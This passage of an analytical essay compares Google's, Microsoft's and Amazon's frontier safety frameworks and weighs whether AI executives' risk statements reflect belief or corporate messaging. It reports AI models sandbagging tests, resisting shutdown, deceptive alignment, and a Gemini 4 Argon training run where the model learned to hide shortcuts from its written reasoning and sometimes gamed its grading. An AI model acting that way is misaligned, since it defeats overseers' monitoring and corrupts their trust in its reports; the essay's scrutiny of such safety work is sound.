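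Companies were also spending more, and Amazon, for example, planned a further increase for 2027. On the day of the accord, Basu notes, OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more independent and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors. By December it had released Astra and an improved version. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. There was no sign of a slowdown yet, but METR was judging the situation in October, only weeks after the essay, which is too soon for one to show.

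Someone who believes Pichai's argument could still find the autumn encouraging. The July break-in did little damage and the president considered the larger danger a hoax, yet six fierce competitors had agreed on common controls by the end of September. By comparison, governments took more than two years after the discovery of the ozone hole to agree on the Montreal Protocol. OpenAI delayed a valuable model before any law required it to. Voters also had an effect. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it hadn't chosen. This is much like Pichai's remark in May that citizens' anxiety causes action in society.

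A critic would reply that the companies agreed only to measures that burdened them little. If a thorough audit cost $100 million, it would be about 0.05% of the $205 billion that Alphabet may invest in 2026, whereas a limit on capability could make a company lose its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and the accord leaves it largely free to do so. The critic could add that fear of extinction can't explain the whole accord, because Trump and Huang supported it while denying that danger, and that they could agree to it because it required so little of them.

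The critic has the stronger argument so far. Pichai said people would unite to lower the risk, but the companies united mostly around ways of observing it. The accord doesn't require anyone to stop building a model if outside auditors find that it's dangerous.

The defender can fairly answer that people responded weakly because they had seen only a small danger, as the argument predicts, and that they would respond more strongly to a worse incident. This could be true, but it makes the timing critical. The earliest date Amodei gave for a swarm that could take over the internet was six months after his essay, which is March 12, 2027. A company that hires its auditor on December 31 will have ten weeks until then, and a company that waits for the control standards will have less than six.

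## Whether the companies' safety frameworks match their leaders' words

Six companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026. Those auditors will need rules to check against, and the main developers have already written some. A *frontier safety framework* is a company's published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Google, Microsoft and Amazon each have one, partly because they promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish one. A framework is better evidence of what a company will do than an interview, because staff have to apply it to real models and outsiders can complain when they don't.

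### How a framework works

Suppose a company is worried that its next model could help someone make a biological weapon. Under a typical framework, it would take these steps:

1. Experts work out how an attack could happen and which difficulties stop most people from carrying one out.
2. The company sets a threshold, such as a model that helps someone without training get past those difficulties.
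3. Staff test whether the model has reached the threshold.
4. If it has, or soon might, the company adds safeguards. Some protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and others stop users from getting dangerous help.
5. Senior people decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they hold back the release.

Testing the models is the hardest part of these frameworks. A model may look harmless because the testers gave it poor tools, so Microsoft tells its staff to retrain the model for the dangerous task or set up several copies to work together. A model may also do badly on purpose if it recognizes a test.

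Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, adds *alert thresholds* a little below its main ones, in case a model crosses a main threshold before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google draws up a response plan, which usually means more safeguards. But if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the main threshold, the plan may be to raise the alert threshold. This is sensible if the alert threshold was too low, though the framework doesn't require anyone outside Google to agree that it was.

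### The three frameworks compared

All three companies' frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and cyberattacks. They differ more on loss of control and on when the companies would stop.

| | Google, April 2026 | Microsoft, February 2026 | Amazon, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, advanced autonomy, loss of control | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research |
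| Loss of control | A lower-tier threshold for models that might undermine "human control" | Defined, but no threshold yet | Not a separate danger |
| Top threshold for AI research | A model can do the work of "any team of researchers at Google" at about the same cost | A model can "fully automate the AI R&D pipeline" at a fraction of the cost | A model can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models |
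| Duty to pause | No release if the remaining risk is unacceptable; training may continue if security is adequate | "We will pause development and deployment" if a risk can't be reduced enough | No release without suitable safeguards |
| Outside review | Where Google considers it appropriate | Qualified outsiders test the model or review Microsoft's own tests | Outsiders helped to assess the Nova Premier model |
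| Who decides | "The appropriate governance function" | Executive officers or their delegates | Senior leadership |
| Exceptions | Allows for rivals' weaker safeguards and for the benefits of publishing a model's weights | Allows for what existing tools already make possible | Counts only help beyond what public tools provide |

Google's top threshold for AI research is stricter than Microsoft's. An AI system that did a research team's work for 90% of the team's cost would cross Google's threshold but probably not Microsoft's, even though it could greatly speed up AI development. Microsoft also has a lower threshold, for models that complete several days' worth of general work on their own, and requires further review before releasing a model that crosses it.

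Neither Google's framework nor Microsoft's mentions extinction. This doesn't show much about how likely the companies think extinction is, since a rule about biological weapons is equally useful whether the attack would kill a million people or everyone.

### Google's thresholds and everyone else's help

Pichai expects people to unite against AI's dangers as those dangers grow. Under its framework, Google uses its own tests to decide when to act, so it doesn't have to wait for people to unite. But the framework still relies on other people to make Google's safeguards sufficient.

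This is clearest in the rules on model theft. Google grades security on the research organization RAND's scale of 1 to 5. For a model that could greatly help with cyberattacks, it recommends only a little more than level 2, even though it says well-resourced governments might want to steal such a model. Its reasoning reflects Pichai's faith in people on a smaller scale. Google says defenders could use AI to protect themselves and "social adaptation" would reduce the harm, so stronger security would probably not be worth hindering innovation.

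This is a reasonable bet for hacking, since companies can repair their software if they get enough warning. It would be a bad bet for a model that could automate AI research, and Google doesn't make it in that case. Google warns that the theft of such a model "could be catastrophic" if people had no effective defence, and recommends level 4. But it adds that this level "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole", and doesn't clearly promise to adopt it if its rivals don't.

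The framework also lets Google consider rivals' models when it judges the risk of misuse. If another public model is just as capable and less well protected, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of getting dangerous help from any one model, independently of the others. The first such model raises the attacker's chance from zero to 20%. If four are already available, a fifth raises it only from 59% to 67%. Google could then truthfully say its model added eight percentage points instead of 20, even though the model was no safer. Every other company could make the same calculation, and none would have a strong reason to improve its safeguards first.

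Version 3.1 also changed how Google deals with loss of control. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that the version published in September 2025 raised the possibility that models might resist being shut down. Version 3.1 has a threshold for models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that Google "cannot rule out" their "significantly undermining human control". The threshold belongs to a new, lower tier for harm that Google defines as "significant but not severe".

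Google's framework puts the loss of human control in its lower tier, which is odd given that Hassabis signed a statement ranking extinction from AI with nuclear war. Google says misalignment risks may only begin to arise at this level and could become severe once models can speed up or automate AI research. The threshold is a useful early warning, and it obliges Google to assess the risk from models that only its own staff use. But Google may accept a model that has crossed it if the model seems very unlikely to have harmful inclinations. That would mean relying on alignment, whereas Suleyman argues that containment should come first.

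The framework is also weaker than the Seoul commitments on one important point, because the commitments covered developing a model as well as deploying it. For misuse, Google requires safeguards against dangerous requests only before it releases a model to outsiders. For AI research and misalignment, it also requires safeguards before risky internal use, but says explicitly that they are not a condition of "further development", although adequate security against theft is. Google could therefore keep training a model it considered too dangerous to release.

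It isn't clear who at Google would make these decisions. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes an internal review council chaired by Helen King and Lila Ibrahim. The framework doesn't specify whether this council is the "appropriate governance function" that approves a release. Its governance section is a single paragraph. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the new version as an improvement but calls that section "thin" and finds that Google still relies on its own judgment.

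Google makes stronger claims about its safety framework in its publicity than in the framework itself. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* describes the framework as protocols that "ensure" its most advanced models remain reliable and "aligned with human values", but the framework says that assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

### Microsoft's missing containment

Microsoft makes the strongest promise of the three. If it finds a risk it can't reduce enough, it "will pause development and deployment" until better safeguards exist. The break-in at Hugging Face showed why it matters that the promise covers development.

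Microsoft also checks its models earlier than Google has to. It looks for warning signs during training, when the main training ends, after later refinements, and before release. It then repeats the check at least every six months. That may be too slow if Amodei's shortest timetable, also six months, is right.

Microsoft's framework includes less containment than Suleyman has promised. For the most dangerous models, Microsoft expects to use hardened computers and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network that holds the weights. These measures are meant to prevent theft, but they would also make it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere. The other safeguards mostly concern users. Microsoft trains a model to refuse harmful requests, watches for abuse, gives customers guidance, and may release the model to trusted groups first.

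Microsoft's framework does not restrict models to one field such as medicine, as humanist superintelligence would, or limit how independently they may act. Microsoft can release a highly autonomous model, but only after "further review and mitigations". The framework also has no equivalent of the emergency brake that Nadella recommended to customers in October 2026. Microsoft had published the framework eight months earlier, so the next version may include one.

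The biggest gap in Microsoft's framework is loss of control, which the company defines well as the point where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The framework describes low, medium, high and critical levels of risk for weapons, hacking and autonomy, but for loss of control Microsoft says only that it is researching how to test for the danger and how much of it to accept. Its promise to pause covers any risk, so it should apply here too, but Microsoft hasn't decided what finding would trigger a pause. Given Suleyman's own doubts about controlling superintelligence, Microsoft could hardly have offered a finished test honestly, but it could have set a provisional limit.

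Suleyman had also asked who decides whether people can be certain of keeping control. At Microsoft, the executive officers in charge of its AI governance programme, or people they appoint, make that decision. They have to be satisfied that the risk is low or medium and that a model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Experts who don't work on the model decide when to bring in outsiders, who sometimes test the model themselves and sometimes only review Microsoft's tests. Nadella has told customers not to rely on a developer's assurances, but outsiders who only review Microsoft's tests have little else to go on.

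In practice, Microsoft works with outside organizations. SecurityBrief Asia reports that over the past year the company worked on AI evaluation with government institutes in the United States, Britain, Australia and Singapore, and set up a testing alliance with 18 universities.

The framework covers Microsoft's own frontier models. It covers another company's model only if Microsoft substantially retrains it, which Microsoft defines as using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. An OpenAI model that Microsoft sells unchanged is not covered, as is also the case under the code of conduct.

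### Amazon's and Nvidia's documents

Amazon's framework covers dangers that Jassy rarely mentions. He has talked about software flaws and jobs, but the framework also covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI that could replace the people who develop frontier models. Jassy told Horowitz that AI had helped rebuild Bedrock's software. That was progress towards a threshold that Amazon associates with severe risk, but the work still needed six engineers, so he wasn't contradicting the framework.

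But Amazon's framework doesn't treat loss of control as a separate danger. Bezos has discussed extinction and the surprises in AI models more openly than the framework does, though the framework reflects more concern than another of Amazon's leaders has expressed.

Amazon's safety framework also applies only to models that Amazon develops. In its report for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a scheme in which companies describe how they manage AI risks, Amazon discusses its Nova models and its "Critical Capability Thresholds". Amazon also sells Claude, which is more capable than Nova, but Anthropic is responsible for testing it.

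Amazon has put its rules into practice. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, tested the model for all three dangers and concluded that Amazon could safely release it. All seven worked for Amazon, but the outside groups Nemesys and METR also took part. Nova Premier was some way behind the best models of 2025, so passing was less of an achievement, and the result didn't show what Amazon would do with a model that failed.

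Nvidia's document is harder to compare. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) states that frontier models "are not currently under development at NVIDIA", but that the company's existing way of rating risks could identify dangerous abilities if they emerged in its advanced models. Huang tells governments not to regulate "hypothetical, theoretical harm", yet his own staff sensibly prepared for harm from a kind of model that Nvidia wasn't building. The document suggests that people at Nvidia consider these dangers worth planning for. It doesn't make Huang a hypocrite, because a company can plan for them voluntarily and still object to a law that requires it.

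An assessment of Nvidia's own models also covers little of the company's effect on the risk, which comes mainly through the chips that other developers use.

### What the law now requires

No law required Amazon, Google and Microsoft to write the first versions of their frameworks. The law now requires such frameworks, so the newer versions are weaker evidence of what anyone at the companies believes.

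California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. They must explain how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, how they use outside assessors, and how they manage the danger from models they use internally. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model they release. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, equal to about 80 seconds of Alphabet's revenue. The law counts a model that evades its developer's control among the possible sources of catastrophe, but it lets each company choose its own thresholds and doesn't require anyone to pause.

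The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, requires more of its signatories. It is voluntary, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed it because following it is an accepted way to comply with the EU's binding AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They may continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives an example of a framework based mainly on the code.

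The first version of Microsoft's framework, from February 2025, covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. A year later the company added manipulation and loss of control, the only two dangers on the EU's list that the first version had left out. Microsoft's list of changes describes the new version as an update following the EU code, SB 53 and a similar New York law. Suleyman had written at length about loss of control three months before the update and may have wanted it included, but Microsoft would have needed to add it whatever he thought.

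The promise to pause is more revealing, because Microsoft made it in the February 2025 version of its framework, five months before the EU finished its code. The Seoul commitments included a similar promise, but Google and Amazon signed those too and wrote weaker rules.

Google's record on loss of control is better than Microsoft's by this standard. The February 2025 version of its safety framework already included an approach to "deceptive alignment", in which a model hides aims that its developers didn't intend. Google chose to do this before the EU required it. It has since expanded its tests of models used only inside the company, but these are harder to interpret because SB 53 now covers them.

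Amazon's framework also dates from February 2025. If a Nova model is powerful enough to fall under the strictest part of the EU code, Amazon has to assess it for loss of control, whether or not the company's own framework mentions that risk.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's conduct in 2025 shows how much can depend on what counts as a release. On March 25 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available as an "experimental" model, and within days anyone could use it free in the Gemini app. Google published no safety results at the time. A model card, a short document about a model's abilities and limits, followed on April 16. Outside experts complained that it contained very little about dangerous abilities.

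By May Google was calling the model a preview. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said that a detailed technical report would come only after the 2.5 models became "generally available", which happened on June 17, 12 weeks after the public began using the model. In August, 60 British members of parliament signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments on openness, which Google denied.

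The complaint was about disclosure, since nobody showed that Google had skipped its tests. Google had a practical reason to wait, because it was still changing the model and a full report would soon have been out of date. But a criminal can use an experimental model as easily as a finished one. The results also mattered because Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached Google's alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, which meant that a later model might soon cross the main threshold.

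This episode fits badly with Pichai's argument, since Google knew how its model had done in the tests and could have told people sooner.

Google then improved its reporting. In November 2025, it released Gemini 3 Pro and published a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). SB 53 wasn't yet in force, but California's governor had signed it that September, so Google knew it would soon have to publish such reports anyway.

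### Gemini 4 Argon

Google was more careful with its next major model. On September 30, 2026, it announced that Gemini 4 Argon would go first to people who defend computer systems (Riley, 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*). This gave them time to find and repair flaws before attackers could use the same abilities. Google's framework allows release to a small, trusted group before a full assessment if someone with the right authority accepts the risk.

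Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October. It covers outside testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and considers whether the model might have underperformed on purpose. At least 30 pages are about loss of control. Google's safety researchers evidently take the danger more seriously than the company's 2025 advice to the White House suggested.

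The report also has a section on "AI control", or safeguards meant to work even if a model has bad aims. Here Google's practice is closer than Microsoft's framework to Suleyman's principle of containment.

One of the report's main findings is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI automates some parts of the work, but people are still involved. This agrees with Pichai's statement in May that the industry hadn't reached recursive self-improvement. Amodei's September essay gave a more alarming account of AI speeding up its own development. Both accounts could be right, because Google was assessing its own research and Amodei was describing the field, where Anthropic may have been ahead.

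But the threshold is vague enough to be a problem. A model crosses it when AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and Google gives no figure. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. If Google's models did the same, Google itself would decide whether that was substantial. If so, the company would have to protect the model much better and make a formal case that it was safe.

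Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports a more worrying result from the model's training. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model then openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, which looked like an improvement. But it had partly learned from the penalty not to mention the shortcuts it took, and the share it left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

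This matters because the framework suggests monitoring a model's reasoning as one safeguard for risky internal use. If training can accidentally make that reasoning less honest, monitoring may fail when Google needs it. Google gave the result as an example of why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning. Dragan and Popa also report that Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit that behavior, although it occasionally tried to game its grading during training. No law obliged Google to publish an embarrassing mistake in such detail, so the disclosure is better evidence of sincerity than most of the framework.

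### Independent grades

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), outside reviewers grade AI companies in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and safety frameworks. The institute published the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, so it isn't neutral about how careful companies should be, but it applies the same standards to all of them. Anthropic came first overall and led in every area except risk assessment, where OpenAI led. Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek got failing grades, but Google did not. In the previous edition, from December 2025, Google came third with a C, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, which both got a C+.

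That edition left out Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, so a different assessment is more useful for comparing all four companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published frameworks, including these four. In late 2025 the research group SaferAI scored twelve frameworks between 8% and 35% on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

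These scores measure what a company has written down, so a company with good safety practices but a short document will score poorly. They also predate the 2026 versions of Google's and Microsoft's frameworks. Even so, they make it hard to argue that "ordinary tools" already have the danger under control, because the scoring criteria come from the same industries as those tools.

The institute's grades for "existential safety" are the most relevant to what these leaders say. They depend largely on whether a company has a credible plan for keeping control of AI much more capable than people. In December 2025, none of the graded companies, which included Google, got better than a D. At the time, Hassabis expected AGI within about a decade.

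## Worldview or corporate messaging

Hassabis could be sincere despite Google's poor grade for its plans to control very capable AI, since he may believe that people will find a better plan in time. But accepting the risk while rejecting doom is also convenient for an executive, because it sounds responsible and doesn't frighten customers.

A worldview and a corporate message should leave different traces. Someone with a worldview should do well on four tests:

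- **Stability:** their position changes when the evidence does, and they can explain why.
- **Audience:** they say much the same thing to investors, politicians, staff and podcast hosts.
- **Cost:** they sometimes say or do things that lose money, customers or political favour.
- **Connection:** the remedy they propose fits the danger they describe, and their company acts on it.

If the executives' position is corporate messaging, it should change with the audience, the government in power and the company's commercial interest. It should require little sacrifice from the company, and its claims may be inconsistent, because few listeners will compare them.

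The hardest test to fake is whether executives give something up for the view they state. Consistency over time is weaker evidence of sincerity, because a competent publicist can keep a message stable for years. A change of emphasis between audiences doesn't prove insincerity, because an honest person can stress different things to different people, as a doctor does with patients and colleagues.

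Most executives' statements probably reflect both sincere belief and corporate interest. People find it easier to believe things that suit them, and an executive who has spent billions on data centres has a strong incentive to find the optimistic arguments persuasive. Companies also choose their leaders. Someone who thought AI had an even chance of killing everyone probably wouldn't want to run Microsoft, and its board probably wouldn't appoint them. Even if the people who do get these jobs are all sincere, their agreement would reflect how they were chosen more than how risky AI is.

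### The four tests, person by person

| Person | Stability | Audience | Cost | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pichai | Mixed: constant faith in people, but no more talk of a "pretty high" risk | Poor: frank with Fridman, much milder with governments | Low: signed an accord that has no penalties | Mixed: needs people to see the danger, but Google's 2025 advice to the White House left out loss of control |
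| Hassabis | Good: has called the risk "non-zero" since 2024 | Fairly good: discusses extinction with reporters and a slower pace at Davos | Some: supported slowing his own field, but couldn't commit Google | Fairly good: wants testing and international rules, but won't estimate the risk |
| Suleyman | Good: has argued for containment since 2023 | Fairly good: more ambitious with staff than with the public | Low so far: Microsoft has no lead to give up | Mixed: Microsoft's framework contains little of his containment |
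| Nadella | Mixed: large changes since 2025, some of which he explained | Fairly good in autumn 2026: similar advice to staff and customers | Low: his advice also helps to sell Microsoft's products | Good on containing models, weaker on who may build them |
| Huang | Poor: went from "extremely unlikely" to "complete nonsense" with no obvious new evidence | Mixed: more careful in Nvidia's press release than on television | Some: insulted the leaders of important customers | Mixed: sells protection against a danger he often plays down |
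| Jassy | Unclear: has said very little about extinction | Unclear | Some: told staff that AI would reduce their numbers | Poor: his remedy for hacking gives agents more freedom |
| Bezos | Unclear: little on extinction since 2023 | Unclear | None visible | Mixed: thinks people too immature for nuclear weapons, but is optimistic about AI |
| Schmidt | Mixed: made light of the danger in 2016, but has warned about it since 2024 | Fairly good | Some: his theory could justify attacks on American data centres | Good: each part of his deterrence theory supports the rest |
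| Gates | Poor: worried about superintelligence in 2015, set it aside in 2023 | Fairly good | None visible | Mixed: expects AI without an upper limit, but worries mostly about misuse |

Hassabis and Suleyman come closest to having a worldview. Both took the risk of catastrophe seriously before the incidents of 2026 made it a normal subject for chief executives, and neither dropped it when Washington lost interest in 2025. Pichai's position looks more like a mixture of worldview and corporate messaging. He has his own argument and repeats parts of it, but mostly leaves out its most alarming premise.

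Nadella did badly on stability, but for a fairly good reason. He admitted he was wrong to expect that alignment would come with scale, which is how someone with a worldview ought to change their mind. His fear that one company might take over the economy is harder to assess, because he expressed it most strongly when Anthropic was starting to compete with Microsoft's office products.

Huang's statements in one week of September 2026 show how much the audience can matter, since he stressed speed to the president and restraint to the general public. On September 14, with President Trump on speakerphone in front of a conference audience, he promised that a slowdown in AI wouldn't happen. The next day he told another conference, "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). That Sunday he told CBS viewers that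 development should go "not faster than we should". The remarks are compatible if Huang thinks nobody is near the safe limit, and even at the second conference he advised companies not to release products until they knew the products were safe.

Nobody in the table has given up very much for their beliefs. Other companies made the most expensive decisions of 2026, when OpenAI delayed Astra and Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release. Google gave its Gemini 4 Argon model to security teams first, which may have cost it some early sales. But Hassabis no longer ran the lab by then, so the decision is better evidence about Google than about him.

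### What the companies tell investors

Investors are a useful comparison to podcast listeners because investors can sue a company that misleads them. American companies file an annual report, called a 10-K, with a section on the risks to their business.

The AI section of Alphabet's *Form 10-K* (2026), filed on February 5, lists harmful content, inaccuracies, discrimination, copyright, defamation, privacy, cybersecurity and the protection of minors. Alphabet adds that some uses of AI "may have broad effects on society" and that it may not find or fix every failure in advance. The section doesn't mention extinction or people losing control of AI. Eight months earlier, Pichai had told Fridman that the underlying risk was "pretty high".

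Pichai's message to shareholders was even more cheerful. "Model intelligence will continue to accelerate," he wrote in Alphabet's annual report, adding that the company was "laser-focused on pushing the next frontiers of foundation models". In May he told *Hard Fork* that labs approaching recursive self-improvement must avoid racing one another. The two statements are compatible, but his message to shareholders didn't include the warning about racing.

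Microsoft was more candid in its 10-K for the year to June 2026. It warned that bad AI practices at Microsoft or other companies could "cause harm to individuals, customers, or society", and that people might have to oversee agents that act autonomously. It also admitted that some AI systems it offers had already had unintended consequences or broken its policies on responsible AI. The 2026 filing left out the vision that had opened the same section a year earlier, of AI making customers "more productive in their work and personal lives".

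Two of Microsoft's warnings concern things its own leaders recommend. Suleyman wants everyone to have an AI companion, but the 10-K warns that users may depend on companions in harmful ways. Nadella supports deliberate pacing, but the 10-K warns that government restrictions on developing advanced models could raise Microsoft's costs or limit its opportunities. These warnings don't contradict the leaders' views, because a companion can help most people and harm some, and a rule can make the world safer while costing shareholders money. But Microsoft's section on AI, like Alphabet's, doesn't mention people losing control of AI, the danger that worries Suleyman most.

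The comparison is less useful for Amazon and Nvidia because Jassy and Huang don't warn about extinction in interviews either. In its report for the year to January 2025, Nvidia had already told investors that concerns about the responsible use of AI could damage its reputation and make it liable. That warning is consistent with Huang's dismissal of doom.

These sections shouldn't be read as what the companies really think. The rules require companies to describe the important risks to an investment, and a 1995 law protects them from many lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, provided they gave investors meaningful warnings. This is why Alphabet's head of investor relations opened the *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* by covering what he called "the Safe Harbor" and referring listeners to the risk factors before Pichai spoke. Amazon's annual report likewise points readers to the risk factors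 before describing the business.

Companies warn investors about many risks because leaving one out can be expensive and adding one costs almost nothing. Risk factors fill about a fifth of Nvidia's *10-K* (2026) and are more than twice as long as its description of the business. The fact that a company lists a risk is therefore weak evidence that it seriously worries anyone there.

Even Microsoft's admission of past failures may reflect legal caution. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet for describing security problems as merely possible after the company had discovered one in its Google+ social network. Alphabet later settled the case for $350 million. Since then, companies have had a strong reason to disclose when a risk they describe has already occurred.

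The absence of extinction from warnings to investors isn't very informative either. Such a warning wouldn't help anyone choose between shares in Alphabet and shares in a supermarket, because an investor would lose just as much with either if everyone died. This is true even though American courts weigh an uncertain event's probability and size to judge whether it is important to investors, and even a 4% chance of losing everything sounds important. The silence about smaller losses of control is odder, because shareholders would want to know that a developer could face lawsuits and lose customers if its AI agent broke into another company's computers.

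### Who profits from calm, and who from alarm

By speaking calmly about AI's risks, these executives protect a lot of revenue. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $68.1 billion for the quarter ending in January 2026, of which $62.3 billion, or about 91%, came from data centres. If a slowdown cut data-centre sales by 25%, Nvidia would lose 23% of its total revenue. Microsoft (2026) put the annual rate of its AI revenue at $37 billion in the spring, up 123% from a year before. By summer, Amazon's AI and chip businesses had each passed an annual revenue rate of $25 billion.

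Commercial interest alone can't explain what these executives say about AI's dangers. It could explain why Nvidia's chief executive is the most dismissive of them, since Nvidia may have the most to lose. But Suleyman is among the most worried, even though his whole job is to build advanced AI.

Alarm can be profitable too, and in September 2026 several critics accused the leaders who wanted to slow down of exactly that. Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before the crash of 2008, called their united front "self-serving". Slashdot's summary gives his four objections:

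1. Language models aren't AGI, so there is nothing meaningful to slow down.
2. Fast competition benefits the companies that are already ahead.
3. Warnings of danger create hype before companies sell shares to the public.
4. Talk of slowing down could hide growth that is already slowing.

Burry's point about share sales deserves attention, since Anthropic had yet to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay, and a product that might overwhelm humanity sounds powerful. But this is an odd way to advertise, because it also invites lawsuits, regulation and public hostility. That same week Altman said that people were "right to be afraid" of AI, which is an unlikely marketing message.

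Burry's other objections are weaker. Models that fall short of AGI have already broken into other companies' systems, so there is something to slow down. If fast competition benefits the leading companies, a slowdown would hurt them, which makes it less self-serving unless they don't intend to carry it out.

Yann LeCun, Meta's former AI chief, attacked Amodei's record in a post quoted by Slashdot. He recalled that Amodei had considered GPT-2, a 2019 language model, too risky to release openly, and wrote that everyone should make fun of Amodei now. OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, did hold back the full model for about nine months, and little harm followed its release. This is a fair reason to discount Amodei's judgment somewhat. But OpenAI was worried about spam and fake news, not extinction, and a false alarm about a weak model doesn't show that Amodei is wrong about a much stronger one.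 LeCun also has an interest here, because he left Meta to start a company developing an alternative to language models.

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team until 2020, thinks talk of extinction distracts from harms such as autonomous weapons. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (October 1, 2026), she said leaders such as Musk, Altman and Amodei were "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should have been discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". She also accused them of lobbying for "self-policing" to avoid liability under existing laws.

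The White House accord supports her point about self-policing, since Trump had praised the industry for policing itself two days earlier. The idea that talk of extinction is a distraction fits Google and Microsoft less well. If it were a useful way to change the subject, they should have raised extinction with lawmakers in 2025, but they talked about China and electricity instead. Google defended ending its weapons pledge by citing global competition, not a greater danger. Her criticism of the word "superintelligence" is harder for Microsoft to answer, because Suleyman's team adopted the name while its models were still behind the best.

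David Sacks has made the accusation for longer. He was the White House's AI "czar" until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science advisers. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). By August 2026 he was saying that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American driving-licence offices notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Sacks himself has invested in AI companies as a venture capitalist.

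In September Sacks said that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he also wrote that the companies wanted the government to suspend competition law "so you can form a cartel", and to set up an approval process that would replace their liability for faulty products.

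He has a point about both. Competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly could also use the agreement to keep prices high. Official approval can protect a company from lawsuits. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that a patient injured by a heart catheter couldn't sue the manufacturer under state law over its design, because federal regulators had approved the device. But a year later it let a patient sue a drug company even though regulators had approved the drug's label. The outcome depends on how Congress writes the law, so a bill could require approval and explicitly preserve liability.

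From December 9, 2026, the European Union treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims don't have to prove the maker was careless. Constantin presents this as the choice Sacks prefers, but the EU's AI Act also imposes safety duties on developers before anyone is hurt.

Most of these critics had companies like Anthropic and OpenAI in mind, but some of the executives in the table could also gain from a slowdown. Microsoft's own models are behind, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late when Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay. A pause by the leaders would give both companies time to catch up. This can't be the whole explanation for Hassabis, who had already said in January that he would like a slightly slower pace. Google had launched Gemini 3 Pro shortly before, so it had less to gain from a slowdown then.

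### What a motive does and doesn't prove

Nvidia would want people to believe that AI is safe, and Anthropic would want them to believe that it is dangerous, whatever the truth. These motives don't show which view is correct. Either company may still be right, and the way to find out is to examine the evidence about AI itself.

Motives matter when people have to take someone's word. Suppose an executive is equally likely to privately think the danger is small or large. An executive who thinks it is small says so publicly 95% of the time, while one who thinks it is large still calls it small 60% of the time because of the job. Hearing the executive call the danger small should then raise a listener's confidence that the executive is sincere from 50% to only about 61%. If an independent scientist who privately thought the danger was large would call it small only 10% of the time, with the other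 numbers unchanged, the same statement would raise the listener's confidence in the scientist's sincerity to about 90%.

An admission of danger is stronger evidence of what an executive believes than reassurance is. With the same figures, an executive who thinks the danger is small calls it large 5% of the time, and one who thinks it is large does so 40% of the time. Hearing an executive call the danger large should therefore raise a listener's confidence that the executive means it to about 89%. This makes Pichai's remark about the underlying risk better evidence of what he thinks than his optimism is, and the same applies to Huang's statement that safety still has to be solved. Amodei's warnings should raise a listener's confidence less if Burry is right that they help to sell shares.

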